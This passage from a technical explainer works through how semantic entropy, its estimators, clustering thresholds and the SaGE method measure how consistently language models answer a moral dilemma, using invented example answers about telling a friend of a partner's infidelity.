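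The formula also works badly with few answers. If all ten labels agree, $p'$ is zero for the other stance, and an error rate of 5% gives a corrected share of about −6%, which is impossible. The evaluator can replace negative values with zero, but for a consistent model the errors that remain all push the share up, so the corrected entropies are still too high on average. Collecting more answers to each question is a better solution.

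### Errors that hide disagreement

A judge that makes the same mistake every time can lower the entropy by making real disagreement look like consistency. Suppose a model recommends telling the friend in half of its answers and leaving it to the partner to confess in the other half. If the judge reads every answer as advice that the friend should find out, and labels them all "tell", the entropy is zero, but the correct value for the recommended action is 0.69 nats.

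A missed reversal in the question can have the same effect. A model that answers yes to both "Should you tell your friend?" and "Should you keep quiet?" has contradicted itself, but a judge that looks only at the answers will label them both "yes" and report perfect agreement. If a model sensibly answers yes to the first question and no to the second, the same judge will report a contradiction.

Partial errors in one direction can also hide disagreement. Suppose 30% of a model's answers recommend silence, and the judge mislabels 40% of those as "tell" but never makes the opposite mistake. Only 18% of the labels are then "don't tell", and the entropy falls from 0.61 to 0.47 nats.

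The simple correction makes this worse. The judge has mislabelled 12% of all the answers, so an evaluator who knows only the overall error rate would set $e$ to 0.12. The formula then gives a corrected share of 8% and an entropy of 0.28 nats, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected figure. To avoid this, the evaluator needs a separate error rate for each direction. If $a$ is the rate at which "tell" answers are labelled "don't tell", and $b$ is the rate for the opposite mistake, the share of "don't tell" answers is

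$$p=\frac{p'-a}{1-a-b}.$$

With $a=0$ and $b=0.4$, this gives 0.18 / 0.6, which is the correct 30%.

Running the same judge again won't reveal such errors, because it will probably repeat them. A second judge helps only if it doesn't make the same errors. The evaluator therefore needs people to label a sample of answers, with enough of each stance to estimate both error rates. If few answers recommend silence, a random sample of 200 might contain only ten that do, too few to tell whether the judge misses 10% of them or 40%. The evaluator could add answers written to recommend silence, including some that quote the case for telling before rejecting it. Error rates on these written answers may differ from those on the model's own, but they would show whether the judge tends to misread one stance more often than the other.

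## Turning groups into an entropy score

After clustering the answers, the evaluator must give each cluster a probability, using either the probabilities the model assigned to its own words or a count of the answers. The two methods usually give similar results, at least on factual questions, but the number of answers and the divisor can change a score greatly.

### Weighting answers by their probability

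A language model gives every token it writes a probability, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. Kuhn and colleagues define the probability of a cluster $c$, for a question $x$, as the sum over all the answers $s$ that belong to it. Semantic entropy is the entropy of the resulting distribution:

$$p(c\mid x)=\sum_{s\in c}p(s\mid x),\qquad \mathrm{SE}(x)=-\sum_{c}p(c\mid x)\ln p(c\mid x).$$

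These sums run over every answer the model could give, which are too many to list. An evaluator has perhaps ten sampled answers, and their probabilities depend heavily on length. If every token has a probability of 0.8, an answer of 25 tokens has a probability of about 0.004 and an answer of 50 tokens about 0.000014. The shorter answer would count about 265 times as much, even if the model were no more likely overall to give that advice.

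Length normalisation replaces the product of the token probabilities with their geometric mean. For an answer of $T$ tokens $t_1,\dots,t_T$,

$$\bar p(s\mid x)=\exp\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\ln p(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1},x)\Big),$$

which is 0.8 for both answers. Kuhn and colleagues interpret this as assuming that uncertainty doesn't depend on length, and they concede that it has little theoretical justification. In their tests it made a large difference for reading-comprehension questions, whose reference answers vary in length, and none for trivia.

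Length normalisation is useful in practice for moral answers because refusals often use a stock sentence. Suppose a model refuses half the time, always in the same ten tokens, and otherwise recommends telling the friend in 50 tokens that differ every time. The refusal has a probability of 0.5, and each piece of advice about 0.000014. With five answers of each kind, the raw probabilities put nearly all the weight on refusing, and the entropy is practically zero. This happens because the refusal has only one wording, while the five pieces of advice cover a tiny fraction of the ways the model could have worded its recommendation. Length normalisation gives each refusal a value of 0.93 and each piece of advice 0.8, so the entropy is 0.690 nats, close to the correct 0.693.

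### Two estimators with one name

The 2023 and 2024 papers share a definition of semantic entropy but estimate it differently. Kuhn and colleagues took the plain average of $-\ln p$ over the clusters $C_1,\dots,C_k$ that they found:

$$\mathrm{SE}(x)\approx-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln p(C_i\mid x).$$

An unweighted average of −ln p over the clusters counts a cluster with one answer as heavily as a cluster with nine. For three clusters with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, it gives 1.34 nats, although the entropy of three outcomes can't exceed ln 3, or 1.10. It can also rank a more consistent model as less consistent, since a 90–10 split scores 1.20 and an even split scores 0.69.

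Kuhn and colleagues call the estimator unbiased, and it would be if every sampled answer contributed a term for its cluster and the cluster probabilities were known. Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models*, call it improper, because an evaluator can sample answers from a model but can't sample clusters directly. They report that a weighted sum over the clusters, with counts as the probabilities, was better at detecting wrong answers. (The 2023 version still predicted errors well in its own tests, probably because a model tends to produce more clusters, and less likely ones, when it doesn't know the answer.)

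Farquhar and colleagues also went back to a weighted sum. They add up the length-normalised probabilities in each cluster and divide by the total for all the sampled answers:

$$P(C_i)=\frac{\sum_{s\in C_i}\bar p(s\mid x)}{\sum_{j}\sum_{s\in C_j}\bar p(s\mid x)},\qquad \mathrm{SE}(x)\approx-\sum_{i=1}^{k}P(C_i)\ln P(C_i).$$

The division is necessary because length-normalised probabilities can add up to more than one. Six answers at 0.8 each already make 4.8.

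A paper that reports "semantic entropy" may use either version. Kossen and colleagues give the 2023 formula as the general method but use a third version, which needs no probabilities.

### Counting answers instead

Farquhar and colleagues introduced that third version, discrete semantic entropy, for GPT-4, whose token probabilities were not available at the time. It uses the share of answers in each cluster as the cluster's probability, so it works with any model that returns text. Hoche and colleagues call the same quantity cluster-assignment entropy.

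Of the ten invented answers about the unfaithful partner, six favour telling the friend, three oppose it and one says that it depends. Grouped by verdict, their discrete semantic entropy is

$$H=-0.6\ln 0.6-0.3\ln 0.3-0.1\ln 0.1\approx 0.898\text{ nats}.$$

Counting discards the token probabilities, but this seems to make little difference. Farquhar and colleagues found that both versions detected wrong answers about equally well. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) compared the two sets of cluster probabilities on factual questions and found them almost identical on average. The formula suggests why this can happen. If all ten answers have the same average token probability, that probability cancels and only the counts remain. The token probabilities did help when a very rare meaning turned up in a small sample, because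 they gave it less weight.

Counting answers over repeated runs is also useful when a model reasons before it answers, because the counts measure how often the reasoning leads to each conclusion. The probabilities of the words in a single answer provide little information about this, since the reasoning may already have determined the answer by the time the model writes "Yes, tell your friend".

### The divisor

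Many evaluators convert entropy into a consistency score by dividing it by a maximum and subtracting the result from one. For the ten answers, dividing by ln 10 gives a consistency of 0.610, but dividing by ln 3, because there are three clusters, gives 0.183 for the same answers and partition.

| Split of ten answers | Entropy (nats) | Consistency, dividing by ln 10 | Consistency, dividing by ln of the clusters found |
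|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1 | undefined, set to 1 |
| 9, 1 | 0.325 | 0.859 | 0.531 |
| 5, 5 | 0.693 | 0.699 | 0 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 0.898 | 0.610 | 0.183 |
| Ten single answers | 2.303 | 0 | 0 |

An even split between two verdicts scores as more consistent than the 6–3–1 split with the first divisor, but less consistent with the second. Dividing by the number of clusters found gives a poor measure of consistency because it captures only how evenly the answers are spread over those clusters. A model with two equally common views gets the same score of zero as a model that never gives the same answer twice.

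Dividing the entropy by the logarithm of the number of answers keeps the order, but it makes the score depend on how many answers the evaluator collected. Ten answers split 6–3–1 and 100 answers split 60–30–10 both have an entropy of 0.898 nats, but the first set has a consistency of 0.610 and the second 0.805. If only two verdicts are possible, ten answers have a consistency of at least 0.699, even when they split evenly.

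When a judge assigns stances from a fixed list, the length of that list is the better divisor because it stays the same for every question and sample size. With four labels ("tell", "don't tell", "depends" and "no answer"), the example scores 0.352. Free clustering has no such list, so it is safest to report the entropy in nats with the number of answers and the number of clusters, from which a reader can compute any of these scores. A report that gives a normalised score should always state the divisor too.

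### Why small samples look too consistent

Suppose each of a model's answers has a 10% chance of advising silence and otherwise recommends telling. The true entropy is 0.325 nats. The chance that ten answers contain no advice of silence is $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, so the evaluator would see perfect consistency on about a third of such questions. On some other questions, advice of silence appears more than once in the ten answers and the entropy comes out too high, but the average over many samples of ten is still too low, at 0.267 nats.

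The measured entropy can be too low even when every stance appears in the sample. If a model gives two stances equally often, ten answers will almost always include both, but usually not five times each, and any uneven split lowers the entropy. The average across samples of ten answers is 0.640 nats, below the true value of 0.693.

*To BEE or not to BEE (2025)* gives the approximate size of the shortfall as

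$$\frac{m-1}{2N},$$

where $m$ is the number of possible outcomes and $N$ the number of samples. With two stances and ten answers that is 0.05 nats, close to both examples. The simplest remedy, the Miller–Madow correction, adds this amount back. *Partitioning the Sample Space for a More Precise Shannon Entropy Estimation* (2025) lists it among the early standard techniques. Applied to the 6–3–1 split, with the three observed clusters as $m$, it adds 2/20 and raises the entropy from 0.898 to 0.998 nats. This is a rough textbook correction that takes no account of stances the evaluator hasn't seen.

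When a question allows more than a few answers, some stances are likely to be rare enough that a small sample can miss them. McCabe and colleagues illustrate this with a distribution in which the second most common meaning is half as common as the first, the third is one-third as common as the first, and so on. With only five meanings, the rarest is expected to appear less than once in ten answers.

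### Estimating what the sample missed

Ecologists have the same problem when they count species, since a short survey misses the rare ones. McCabe and colleagues borrow their solution, which uses the singletons, meaning the clusters that contain a single answer:

1. Divide the number of singletons by the number of answers. This estimates the missing mass, the probability that the next answer will have a meaning not yet seen. The 6–3–1 split has one singleton, so the estimate is 0.1.
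2. Shrink the observed shares to make room for the missing mass. Here 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.54, 0.27 and 0.09.
3. Divide each cluster's contribution to the entropy by the probability that a cluster of that size would appear in the sample at all. A rare cluster that did appear thereby also stands in for similar ones that didn't.

With $\tilde p_i$ for the shrunken shares and $n$ for the number of answers, the result is the Chao–Shen estimator:

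$$\hat H=-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{\tilde p_i\ln\tilde p_i}{1-(1-\tilde p_i)^n}.$$

For the 6–3–1 split it gives 1.057 nats.

The estimator has two weaknesses. If there are no singletons, it puts the missing mass at zero and doesn't shrink the shares. If every answer is a singleton, it breaks down because it shrinks every share to zero. McCabe and colleagues address both by estimating the semantic alphabet size, the number of distinct meanings the model could produce for a question. They calculate one estimate from the singletons, which is 3.33 for the example, and a second from the entailment probabilities between all pairs of answers. The second can be, say, 3.6 where a strict partition has three groups. They take the larger estimate, or the second if every answer is a singleton, and multiply each share by the ratio of observed to estimated clusters. For the 6–3–1 split, the result is still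 1.057 unless the second estimate exceeds 3.33.

They tested this on five open models with up to 12 billion parameters and four sets of factual questions. The true entropy of a model's answers is unknown, so they used the probability-weighted entropy of 100 answers as a reference and measured how far estimates from ten answers were from it. Their new estimator had the lowest error in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. The mean squared error averaged 1.04 for plain counts, 0.70 for Chao–Shen and 0.51 for the new estimator. The new estimator reduced the error of plain counts by 31% to 64%, and by the most on biomedical questions, where plain counts had done worst.

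That is a real improvement, but the remaining error is large. A mean squared error of 0.51 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.7, presumably in nats, which is roughly the difference in entropy between a model that always gives the same verdict and one that picks between two verdicts with equal probability.

For moral answers, the greater worry is that the correction amplifies grouping mistakes. McCabe and colleagues took the clusters as given and acknowledge that wrongly separated answers can push the final score too high. Suppose ten answers agree, but the grouping method wrongly splits one off. Plain counting gives 0.325 nats instead of zero. The Chao–Shen correction counts the stray answer as evidence of further unseen meanings and gives 0.526. Two-way entailment tends to produce many false singletons from long moral answers, so the correction would be largest when the singletons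 are grouping errors.

A genuine rare answer can also inflate the corrected entropy. On three questions, one model had a rare second meaning that happened to appear among the first ten answers, and the corrected entropy was about ten times the reference value. This could easily happen with a model that almost always gives the same advice.

McCabe and Huang (2026), in *SENECA*, explain that no correction is reliable in every case, because no unbiased estimator of entropy exists in general and estimators with low bias tend to vary widely between samples. Their own method estimates the missing mass by looking for a value consistent with the shares it implies. In simulations with ten samples, it had the lowest average error for every type of distribution when there were more than ten possible outcomes. With ten or fewer, the competing James–Stein estimator did very well. Verdicts from a short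 list have ten or fewer possible outcomes, while complete moral arguments probably have more.

None of these corrections helps with a unanimous result. If all ten answers recommend telling, there are no singletons, the Miller–Madow correction is zero, and the score stays at zero. Yet ten unanimous answers are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a model that advises silence up to 26% of the time. An evaluator would need 59 unanimous answers to bring that figure down to 5%.

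A Bayesian estimate at least shows this uncertainty. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget (2025)* describes a method that starts with a prior belief about the cluster probabilities, updates it with each answer and reports a mean and a variance for the entropy. The method can also treat the number of meanings as unknown. In a much simpler version with two stances, where every split between them is equally likely beforehand, ten unanimous answers give an expected entropy of 0.25 nats. This figure depends on the prior, and the right prior for a moral dilemma is hard to determine.

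Aichberger and colleagues deliberately search for the missing meanings. Their method finds the tokens that matter most to an answer's meaning, replaces one with a likely alternative that would change the meaning, and lets the model continue from there. It then reweights the new answers to correct for the substitution. They tested the method on factual questions, but it might work well for moral advice, because the decisive token is often the first. Replacing "Yes" with "No" would immediately produce the case for silence, and the probability of "No" would indicate how often to expect it. The method requires token probabilities and control over the model's output, which may not be available for closed models.

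### Pooling answers from several wordings

With a paraphrase set, the evaluator can pool the answers to all the wordings and compute one entropy, or compute an entropy for each wording and take the average. If a model always recommends telling under one wording and silence under another, its pooled entropy is 0.693 nats and its average is zero. If a second model splits its answers evenly between telling and silence under both wordings, both figures are 0.693 nats. The pooled entropy can't distinguish the two models, and the average alone would make the first look perfectly consistent.

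Xia and colleagues describe clustering methods as grouping answers to a question with answers to its paraphrases, which produces the pooled figure. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed? (2026)* mentions SAC3, a method that also samples across different models. The variation it measures therefore includes disagreement between models, which is not evidence that any one model is inconsistent.

It is better to report both the average and the pooled entropy, since the difference between them measures the effect of the wording. But small samples inflate this difference, because each entropy in the average comes from fewer answers than the pooled entropy does, so the average underestimates its true value by more. For example, suppose a model is equally likely to choose telling or silence whatever the wording, and gives two answers to each of five wordings. The expected average entropy is 0.347 nats and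 the expected pooled entropy is 0.640, so the wording seems to account for 0.29 nats when it has no effect. With one answer per wording, the average is always zero, so all of the pooled entropy is attributed to the wording.

An evaluator can check for this by shuffling the answers among the wordings many times and recomputing the difference each time. Only the part of the original difference that exceeds the shuffled values is evidence that the wording matters.

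### What a high entropy leaves open

If a model recommends telling five times and silence five times, the entropy is 0.693 nats, whatever the reason for the split. The model may be unstable, so that chance determines which verdict it presents as the right one. Or the question may be ambiguous. "Your partner's infidelity" might refer to a rumour or to something the person saw, and a model that fills in this detail differently each time can give different advice without being inconsistent. Or the model may treat both options as defensible but present only one in each answer.

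Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that they don't separate variation inherent in the question from variation due to missing knowledge. The technical terms for the two are aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, but they are of limited help because papers use them differently. Xia and colleagues count ambiguous prompts and questions with several valid answers as aleatoric, and a model's ignorance as epistemic. Aichberger and colleagues show that semantic entropy equals the aleatoric part of a model's uncertainty, but they use "aleatoric" for all the variation in a single model's answers, including variation that Xia and colleagues would attribute to ignorance.

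Factual questions can have several good answers too. McCabe and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo generate such questions and kept 131 of them, including one that asks for a piece of music by Beethoven. A model that names a different sonata each time has high entropy without making a mistake. The researchers note that their measures detect diversity of meaning, which does not necessarily indicate error. Anyone can check that the Beethoven answers are all correct, but no such check exists for answers to a contested dilemma.

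Further questions to the model can narrow down the cause. An evaluator can test for ambiguity by writing several clarified versions of a question and collecting answers to each, a procedure adapted from a method by Hou and colleagues that Xia and colleagues describe. The arithmetic is the same as for pooling, with clarifications in place of paraphrases. If the answers agree within each clarified version but differ between versions, the original question was underspecified.

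If the answers still vary once the facts are fixed, the evaluator can ask in each run whether the option the model didn't recommend is also acceptable. A model that recommends telling in one run and silence in the next, and accepts the alternative both times, may hold a single permissive view. If it condemns the alternative both times, its answers contradict each other. The evaluator would need to group these replies too. Because a model may call any alternative acceptable out of politeness, the evaluator should include some dilemmas where one option is plainly wrong.

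## How the strictness of grouping changes measured consistency

The ten answers about the unfaithful partner can score 0.43 or 0.74 for consistency, depending on the grouping threshold, which sets how similar two answers must be to share a cluster. The threshold is usually a cutoff on cosine distance with embeddings, can be a minimum probability of entailment with an NLI model, and is a sentence in the prompt with an LLM judge.

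Suppose an evaluator uses agglomerative clustering, which merges the closest clusters until the remaining distances exceed the cut. In this example, the distances are invented, like the answers. Answers of the same kind merge at distances between 0.04 and 0.08. The two kinds that favour telling merge at 0.12, the "it depends" answer joins them at 0.16, and "stay out of it" joins at 0.22. The table gives the result for five cuts, where consistency is 1 − (entropy / ln 10).

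| Cut on cosine distance | Cluster sizes | Entropy (nats) | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | ten single answers | 2.303 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 3, 3, 3, 1 | 1.314 | 0.429 |
| 0.14 | 6, 3, 1 | 0.898 | 0.610 |
| 0.18 | 7, 3 | 0.611 | 0.735 |
| 0.25 | 10 | 0 | 1 |

The three middle partitions all make sense. The first separates answers by what the person should do, the second by whether they favour telling, and the third by whether they leave telling open at all. But an evaluator who moved the cut from 0.10 to 0.14 would report a consistency 0.18 higher for the same answers. The score also changes in jumps. Any cut between 0.12 and 0.16 gives 0.610, and a cut just above 0.16 gives 0.735.

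The entropy is ln 10 when each of the ten answers has its own cluster and zero when they all share one. These values are the same for every model, whatever its answers recommend, so they provide no information about the model. In Shrivastava and colleagues' crisis simulations, two-way entailment put nearly every answer in its own cluster.

### Why merging clusters never raises the entropy

Take two clusters with shares $p$ and $q$. Merging them replaces two terms of the entropy, $-p\ln p-q\ln q$, with the single term $-(p+q)\ln(p+q)$. The entropy falls by the difference, which is

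$$(p+q)\left[-\frac{p}{p+q}\ln\frac{p}{p+q}-\frac{q}{p+q}\ln\frac{q}{p+q}\right].$$

The expression in brackets is the entropy of the split inside the merged cluster. Entropy is never negative, so merging can't raise the discrete semantic entropy. Merging the two groups of three that favour telling lowers the entropy by 0.6 × 0.693 = 0.416 nats, from 1.314 to 0.898. Adding the single "it depends" answer to these six lowers it by another 0.287 nats.

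Entropy depends only on the sizes of the clusters. If the evaluator merged "tell at once" with "stay out of it", the sizes would again be 6, 3 and 1 and the entropy 0.898, although the largest cluster would now contain opposite advice. So a fall in entropy may mean that a looser threshold has removed a trivial distinction or that it has hidden a contradiction, and the evaluator has to read the clusters to find out which.

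Loosening the threshold can raise the entropy under the entailment algorithm, which compares each new answer with the first member of each cluster. This can't happen in agglomerative clustering with single, complete or average linkage, because a higher cut only merges existing clusters. Suppose that at a strict threshold answer B matches C and D, and no other pair among A, B, C and D matches. If the algorithm processes the answers in alphabetical order, A is alone and the other three share a cluster, so the entropy is 0.56 nats. If the threshold is loosened just enough for A and B to match, B joins A's cluster. C and D match neither A nor each other, so each forms its own cluster and the entropy rises to 1.04 nats.

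DBSCAN can behave the same way if the evaluator drops the answers it labels as noise. If eight answers form one cluster and the other two are noise, the entropy is zero. A wider radius that connects those two to each other, but not to the eight, makes them a second cluster and raises the entropy to 0.50.

### How a threshold can reverse a ranking

Suppose two models each answer the question about the friend ten times. Model A always recommends telling, but four of its answers are to tell at once, three are to give the partner a chance to confess first, and three are to wait for proof. Model B recommends telling at once seven times and staying out of it three times.

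| Grouping | Consistency of A | Consistency of B | More consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer alone | 0 | 0 | tie |
| By recommended action | 0.527 | 0.735 | B |
| By verdict | 1 | 0.735 | A |
| All answers together | 1 | 1 | tie |

Model A varies in the details of a single verdict, and strict grouping counts each variation as a disagreement. Model B gives fewer kinds of answer, but they conflict on whether the friend should find out. If the two models behave like this on most questions, the order of their average scores will also reverse. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's moral verdicts show a milder effect in real data, since GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5 looked about equally consistent on the five-way scale but not on the two-way one.

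Loosening a cosine threshold would not necessarily produce the verdict row of the table, because the threshold controls how much answers in a cluster can differ but not in what way. Many encoders place a sentence very close to its negation. If "tell your friend" is closer to "don't tell your friend" than to "tell your friend once you have proof", B's answers merge first. B then gets a perfect score while A stays at 0.527, which is the worst result for someone who cares about contradictions.

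### How well the methods match human groupings

An evaluator can check whether a method groups answers too strictly or too loosely by comparing its groups with human groupings of the same answers by meaning. McCabe and colleagues made this comparison on their 131 questions with several correct answers, which are not moral questions and can be answered in one or a few words. GPT-4o-mini answered each question 100 times, and one person sorted the answers.

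They used three measures of agreement:

- **Pairwise agreement** is the share of all pairs of answers that the method and the person treat alike, either both putting the two answers together or both keeping them apart.
- **The Fowlkes–Mallows index** ignores pairs that both keep apart. It takes the share of the method's matches that the person also made and the share of the person's matches that the method also made, and computes their geometric mean.
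- **Normalised mutual information** measures how much an answer's cluster in one partition reveals about its cluster in the other. The usual version divides the information the partitions share by the average of their entropies.

All three measures equal 1 when the partitions are identical. Suppose a person sorts the ten invented answers into groups of 3, 3, 3 and 1, and a method merges the two groups that favour telling. The two partitions disagree on 9 of the 45 pairs, so pairwise agreement is 0.80. The Fowlkes–Mallows index is 0.71 and the normalised mutual information is 0.81. Yet the consistency score is 0.429 for the person's partition and 0.610 for the method's. The final score can therefore have a large error even when agreement is around 0.8.

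The next table lists the published averages for questions where the person found more than one meaning among the answers. Both entailment methods required entailment in each direction.

| Method | Fowlkes–Mallows | Normalised mutual information | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment, judged by GPT-4o-mini | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Entailment, judged by an NLI model | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
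| DBSCAN, radius 0.075 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.82 |

The NLI model, a version of DeBERTa, saw the answers without the question. DBSCAN used cosine distances between embeddings from the encoder bge-base-en-v1.5. Each method comes first on one measure, but the gaps are too small to establish a winner with a single annotator. McCabe and colleagues chose the NLI model for the rest of their work because it performed about as well as GPT-4o-mini at a lower cost. DBSCAN had an advantage because its radius, 0.075, was one of four tried on the same labels. HDBSCAN, a variant that doesn't need a fixed radius, scored only 0.68, 0.52 and 0.69.

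For measuring consistency, it matters more that a method keeps unanimous answers in one cluster. McCabe and colleagues give separate averages for questions with unanimous answers, but these are hard to interpret. A wider radius should make DBSCAN more likely to find a single cluster, yet its normalised mutual information falls from 0.65 at a radius of 0.05 to 0.25 at 0.15. Relying on these figures would be unwise until someone explains that pattern.

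### Published threshold sweeps

On the questions where the person found several meanings, widening DBSCAN's radius from 0.05 to 0.15 lowered normalised mutual information from 0.71 to 0.27 and pairwise agreement from 0.82 to 0.66. The Fowlkes–Mallows index fell much less, from 0.86 to 0.79, possibly because merging too many answers still keeps together every pair the person matched. An evaluator who looked only at this index could therefore miss much of the loss of agreement with the person's grouping.

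Hoche and colleagues swept the similarity threshold for their trained encoder over 18 combinations of model and dataset, all with factual or visual questions. The scores show how well discrete semantic entropy predicted wrong answers (0.5 is guessing):

| Similarity needed to share a cluster | Average score |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.656 |
| 0.4 | 0.693 |
| 0.5 | 0.724 |
| 0.6 | 0.743 |
| 0.7 | 0.751 |

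The threshold alone changed the score by 0.095, nearly as much as the 0.116 that semantic entropy gained when the same researchers replaced the NLI model with their encoder. The score was still rising at 0.7, so the best setting may be stricter than any they tried.

Abdaljalil, Kurban and colleagues (2025) also got their best results with strict grouping in *SINdex*, where they used average linkage to cluster answers to four sets of factual questions. Detection of wrong answers improved as the similarity threshold rose from 0.70 to 0.95, then became worse above 0.95. However, they marked an answer as correct only if its embedding had a similarity above 0.95 to the reference answer, which may have favoured a clustering threshold near that value.

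Their worked example shows that the grouping method can greatly change the measured entropy even for very short answers. Six replies to a question about the third planet from the sun include three for Earth, two for Saturn and one for Mars. Embedding clustering produced these three groups, with an entropy of 1.01 nats. Two-way entailment produced five groups, with an entropy of 1.56 nats. It separated "It is not Earth, it's Saturn" from "The answer is Saturn" because the first entails the second but doesn't follow from it. Moral advice often has this form, as when an answer rejects staying silent before recommending that the person speak up.

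These sweeps don't show that strict thresholds are right for moral answers. Short factual answers with the same meaning are often worded almost identically, so a strict threshold separates answers that differ in meaning without splitting up many paraphrases. Paragraphs of moral advice with the same meaning vary much more in wording. Thresholds in these tests are also scored by how well the resulting entropies rank questions by risk of error. That ranking can be good even if every entropy is too high, but a consistency score needs the entropy values to be accurate too.

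No published study seems to have varied the grouping threshold on free-form moral answers. The nearest moral example, *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024), compares 39 models by their choices in ethically complex scenarios and varies how alike two models must be to count as similar. At lenient settings nearly all the models were connected, which the paper interprets as a shared core of moral reasoning. As the threshold tightened, the Llama models gradually became disconnected. Although this threshold applied to whole models rather than individual answers, it had much the same effect, since the apparent amount of agreement depended on how strict it was.

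*Bridging the Narrative Divide* (2025) groups political posts from different platforms by the narrative they express. As a check, people judged 50 pairs of texts at each of five levels of cosine similarity. They considered 74% of pairs alike at a similarity of 0.60, 90% at 0.70 and 98% at 0.80. The researchers adopted 0.70 as their cutoff.

That cutoff also separates many texts that people would have put together. Just below it, people still considered most pairs alike, including about three quarters of those at 0.60. With only 50 pairs per level, the true rate behind the 90% figure could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 97%. Two posts can also express a similar narrative without recommending the same thing, so the cutoff would need a new check before anyone used it on moral advice.

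### Choosing a threshold

An evaluator can fit the threshold to human groupings of moral answers, fix it in advance, or report the score over a range of thresholds.

Fitting the threshold to human groupings has the clearest justification, because the threshold then reproduces distinctions that people make. The evaluator asks people to group a sample of answers by a stated unit, such as the recommended action, and picks the threshold whose clusters best match theirs. It makes sense to compare both pairs of answers and entropies, because entropies can differ widely when most pairs match, and can be equal even when the wrong two clusters have been merged. The sample should come from questions outside the final test, or the threshold will partly fit peculiarities of the test questions.

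People can agree on whether two moral answers are equivalent. Bonagiri and colleagues selected 500 items from their collection of moral questions and had three raters judge whether pairs of answers were semantically equivalent. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.868. Judgments like these could be used to set a threshold for grouping moral answers, but "semantically equivalent" doesn't specify whether answers that give different reasons or conditions count as different. Raters can therefore agree with each other while applying a stricter or looser standard than the evaluator needs.

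A fitted threshold also applies only to the encoder and the kind of answer it was fitted on. For factual answers and a multilingual encoder, *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) reports a cosine threshold of 0.75, chosen after an evaluation by native speakers. This is not necessarily looser than Abdaljalil and colleagues' 0.95, because different encoders spread their similarities over different ranges.

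A comparison of consistency needs the same threshold for every model. A looser threshold for one model would allow it more variation than the others, and could cancel the difference the evaluator wants to measure. Raveendran and colleagues fitted separate distance thresholds to predict errors, and these were on average about twice as loose for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat as for Falcon-7B-Instruct. That is reasonable when the aim is to find each model's mistakes, but it would distort a comparison of their consistency.

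Fixing the threshold in advance prevents an evaluator from choosing, even unconsciously, the setting that gives the most striking result. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) groups two answers if an NLI model gives entailment a probability above 0.5 in both directions. This is slightly stricter than requiring only that entailment be the most probable of the three labels, which can happen at a probability of 0.4. Hoche and colleagues also used 0.5, for cosine similarity, and kept it after their sweep showed that 0.7 would have scored 0.027 higher. They explain that choosing the threshold from the evaluation results would have made their method depend on the data used to test it.

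A threshold fixed in advance can be a bad choice. For example, with an ordinary encoder, a cosine threshold of 0.5 might put every answer to a moral question in the same cluster.

The evaluator can also fix the number of clusters instead of the threshold. Morlat and colleagues grouped their moral scenarios into six clusters, which matched the six intended actions almost perfectly (0.976 out of 1), even without a language model's summaries. They knew the right number because they had designed the scenarios, but nobody knows the right number for a model's answers to a new dilemma.

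Reporting consistency over a range of grouping strictness shows whether a ranking of models depends on the setting. In the two-model example, B's consistency is 0.735 whether the evaluator groups by action or by verdict, while A's rises from 0.527 to 1, so the ranking reverses. A steep rise as the grouping loosens suggests that the answers vary in detail. A score that barely changes suggests that they disagree about the verdict, provided that each of the looser clusters contains a single verdict.

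But the range of strictness settings still has to be chosen. If it includes both extremes, every model's score runs from 0 to 1 unless its answers are word-for-word the same, while a narrow range can miss the setting at which two models swap ranks. If the ranking reverses within the range, a reader choosing a model still has to decide which differences between answers matter. It helps to label the ends of the range by what they separate, for example "same action" and "same verdict", and to check by hand that the clusters fit those labels.

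## SaGE: scoring consistency through rules of thumb

SaGE (Semantic Graph Entropy) scores moral consistency from the similarities between texts, without clusters or a grouping threshold. Instead of comparing the answers themselves, the evaluator can use a language model to infer a rule of thumb (RoT), a one-sentence moral principle, from each answer and compare these rules.

### From a question to a score

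The questions come from a collection that Ziems, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *The Moral Integrity Corpus*, built from 38,000 exchanges between people and chatbots. Human annotators added 99,000 rules of thumb that could explain why a reply seems acceptable or objectionable. Bonagiri and colleagues drew 10,000 of the exchanges at random and put each question through five steps:

1. **Paraphrase the question.** Vicuna-13B, an open chatbot model, wrote five paraphrases of each question, with the instruction not to change the meaning. The researchers kept those with a ParaScore above 0.8. ParaScore is higher when a paraphrase keeps the meaning but uses different words.
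2. **Collect answers.** Eleven models answered the paraphrases. Because of API limits, the scores for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 cover only 10% of the collection.
3. **Infer a rule.** A language model read each question with its answer and wrote a rule of thumb to match.
4. **Embed the rules.** A sentence encoder built on DeBERTa turned each rule into a vector.
5. **Compute one score per question.** The vectors form the points of a graph that connects every pair, and the score depends on the cosine similarities between them. The researchers intend a higher score to mean more consistency.

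A model's overall score is its average over the questions. The paper also reports a second score, calculated by skipping steps 3 and 4 and embedding the answers themselves. The researchers published the 50,000 paraphrased questions, the answers and the rules as the Moral Consistency Corpus, available as *MCC* (2024). They warn that nobody has read all the generated paraphrases and rules.

A paraphrase can slightly change a moral question. In his master's thesis *Towards Trustworthy AI*, which has a chapter on SaGE, Bonagiri (2025) gives two questions that he considers identical in meaning, "Should you tell your friend about their partner's infidelity?" and "Is it right to inform a friend that their romantic partner is cheating?" But the second can be read as asking only whether telling is permissible. A model that considers telling permissible but optional could say yes to the second and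 hedge on the first without contradicting itself, and SaGE would probably still lower its score.

### Why compare rules instead of answers

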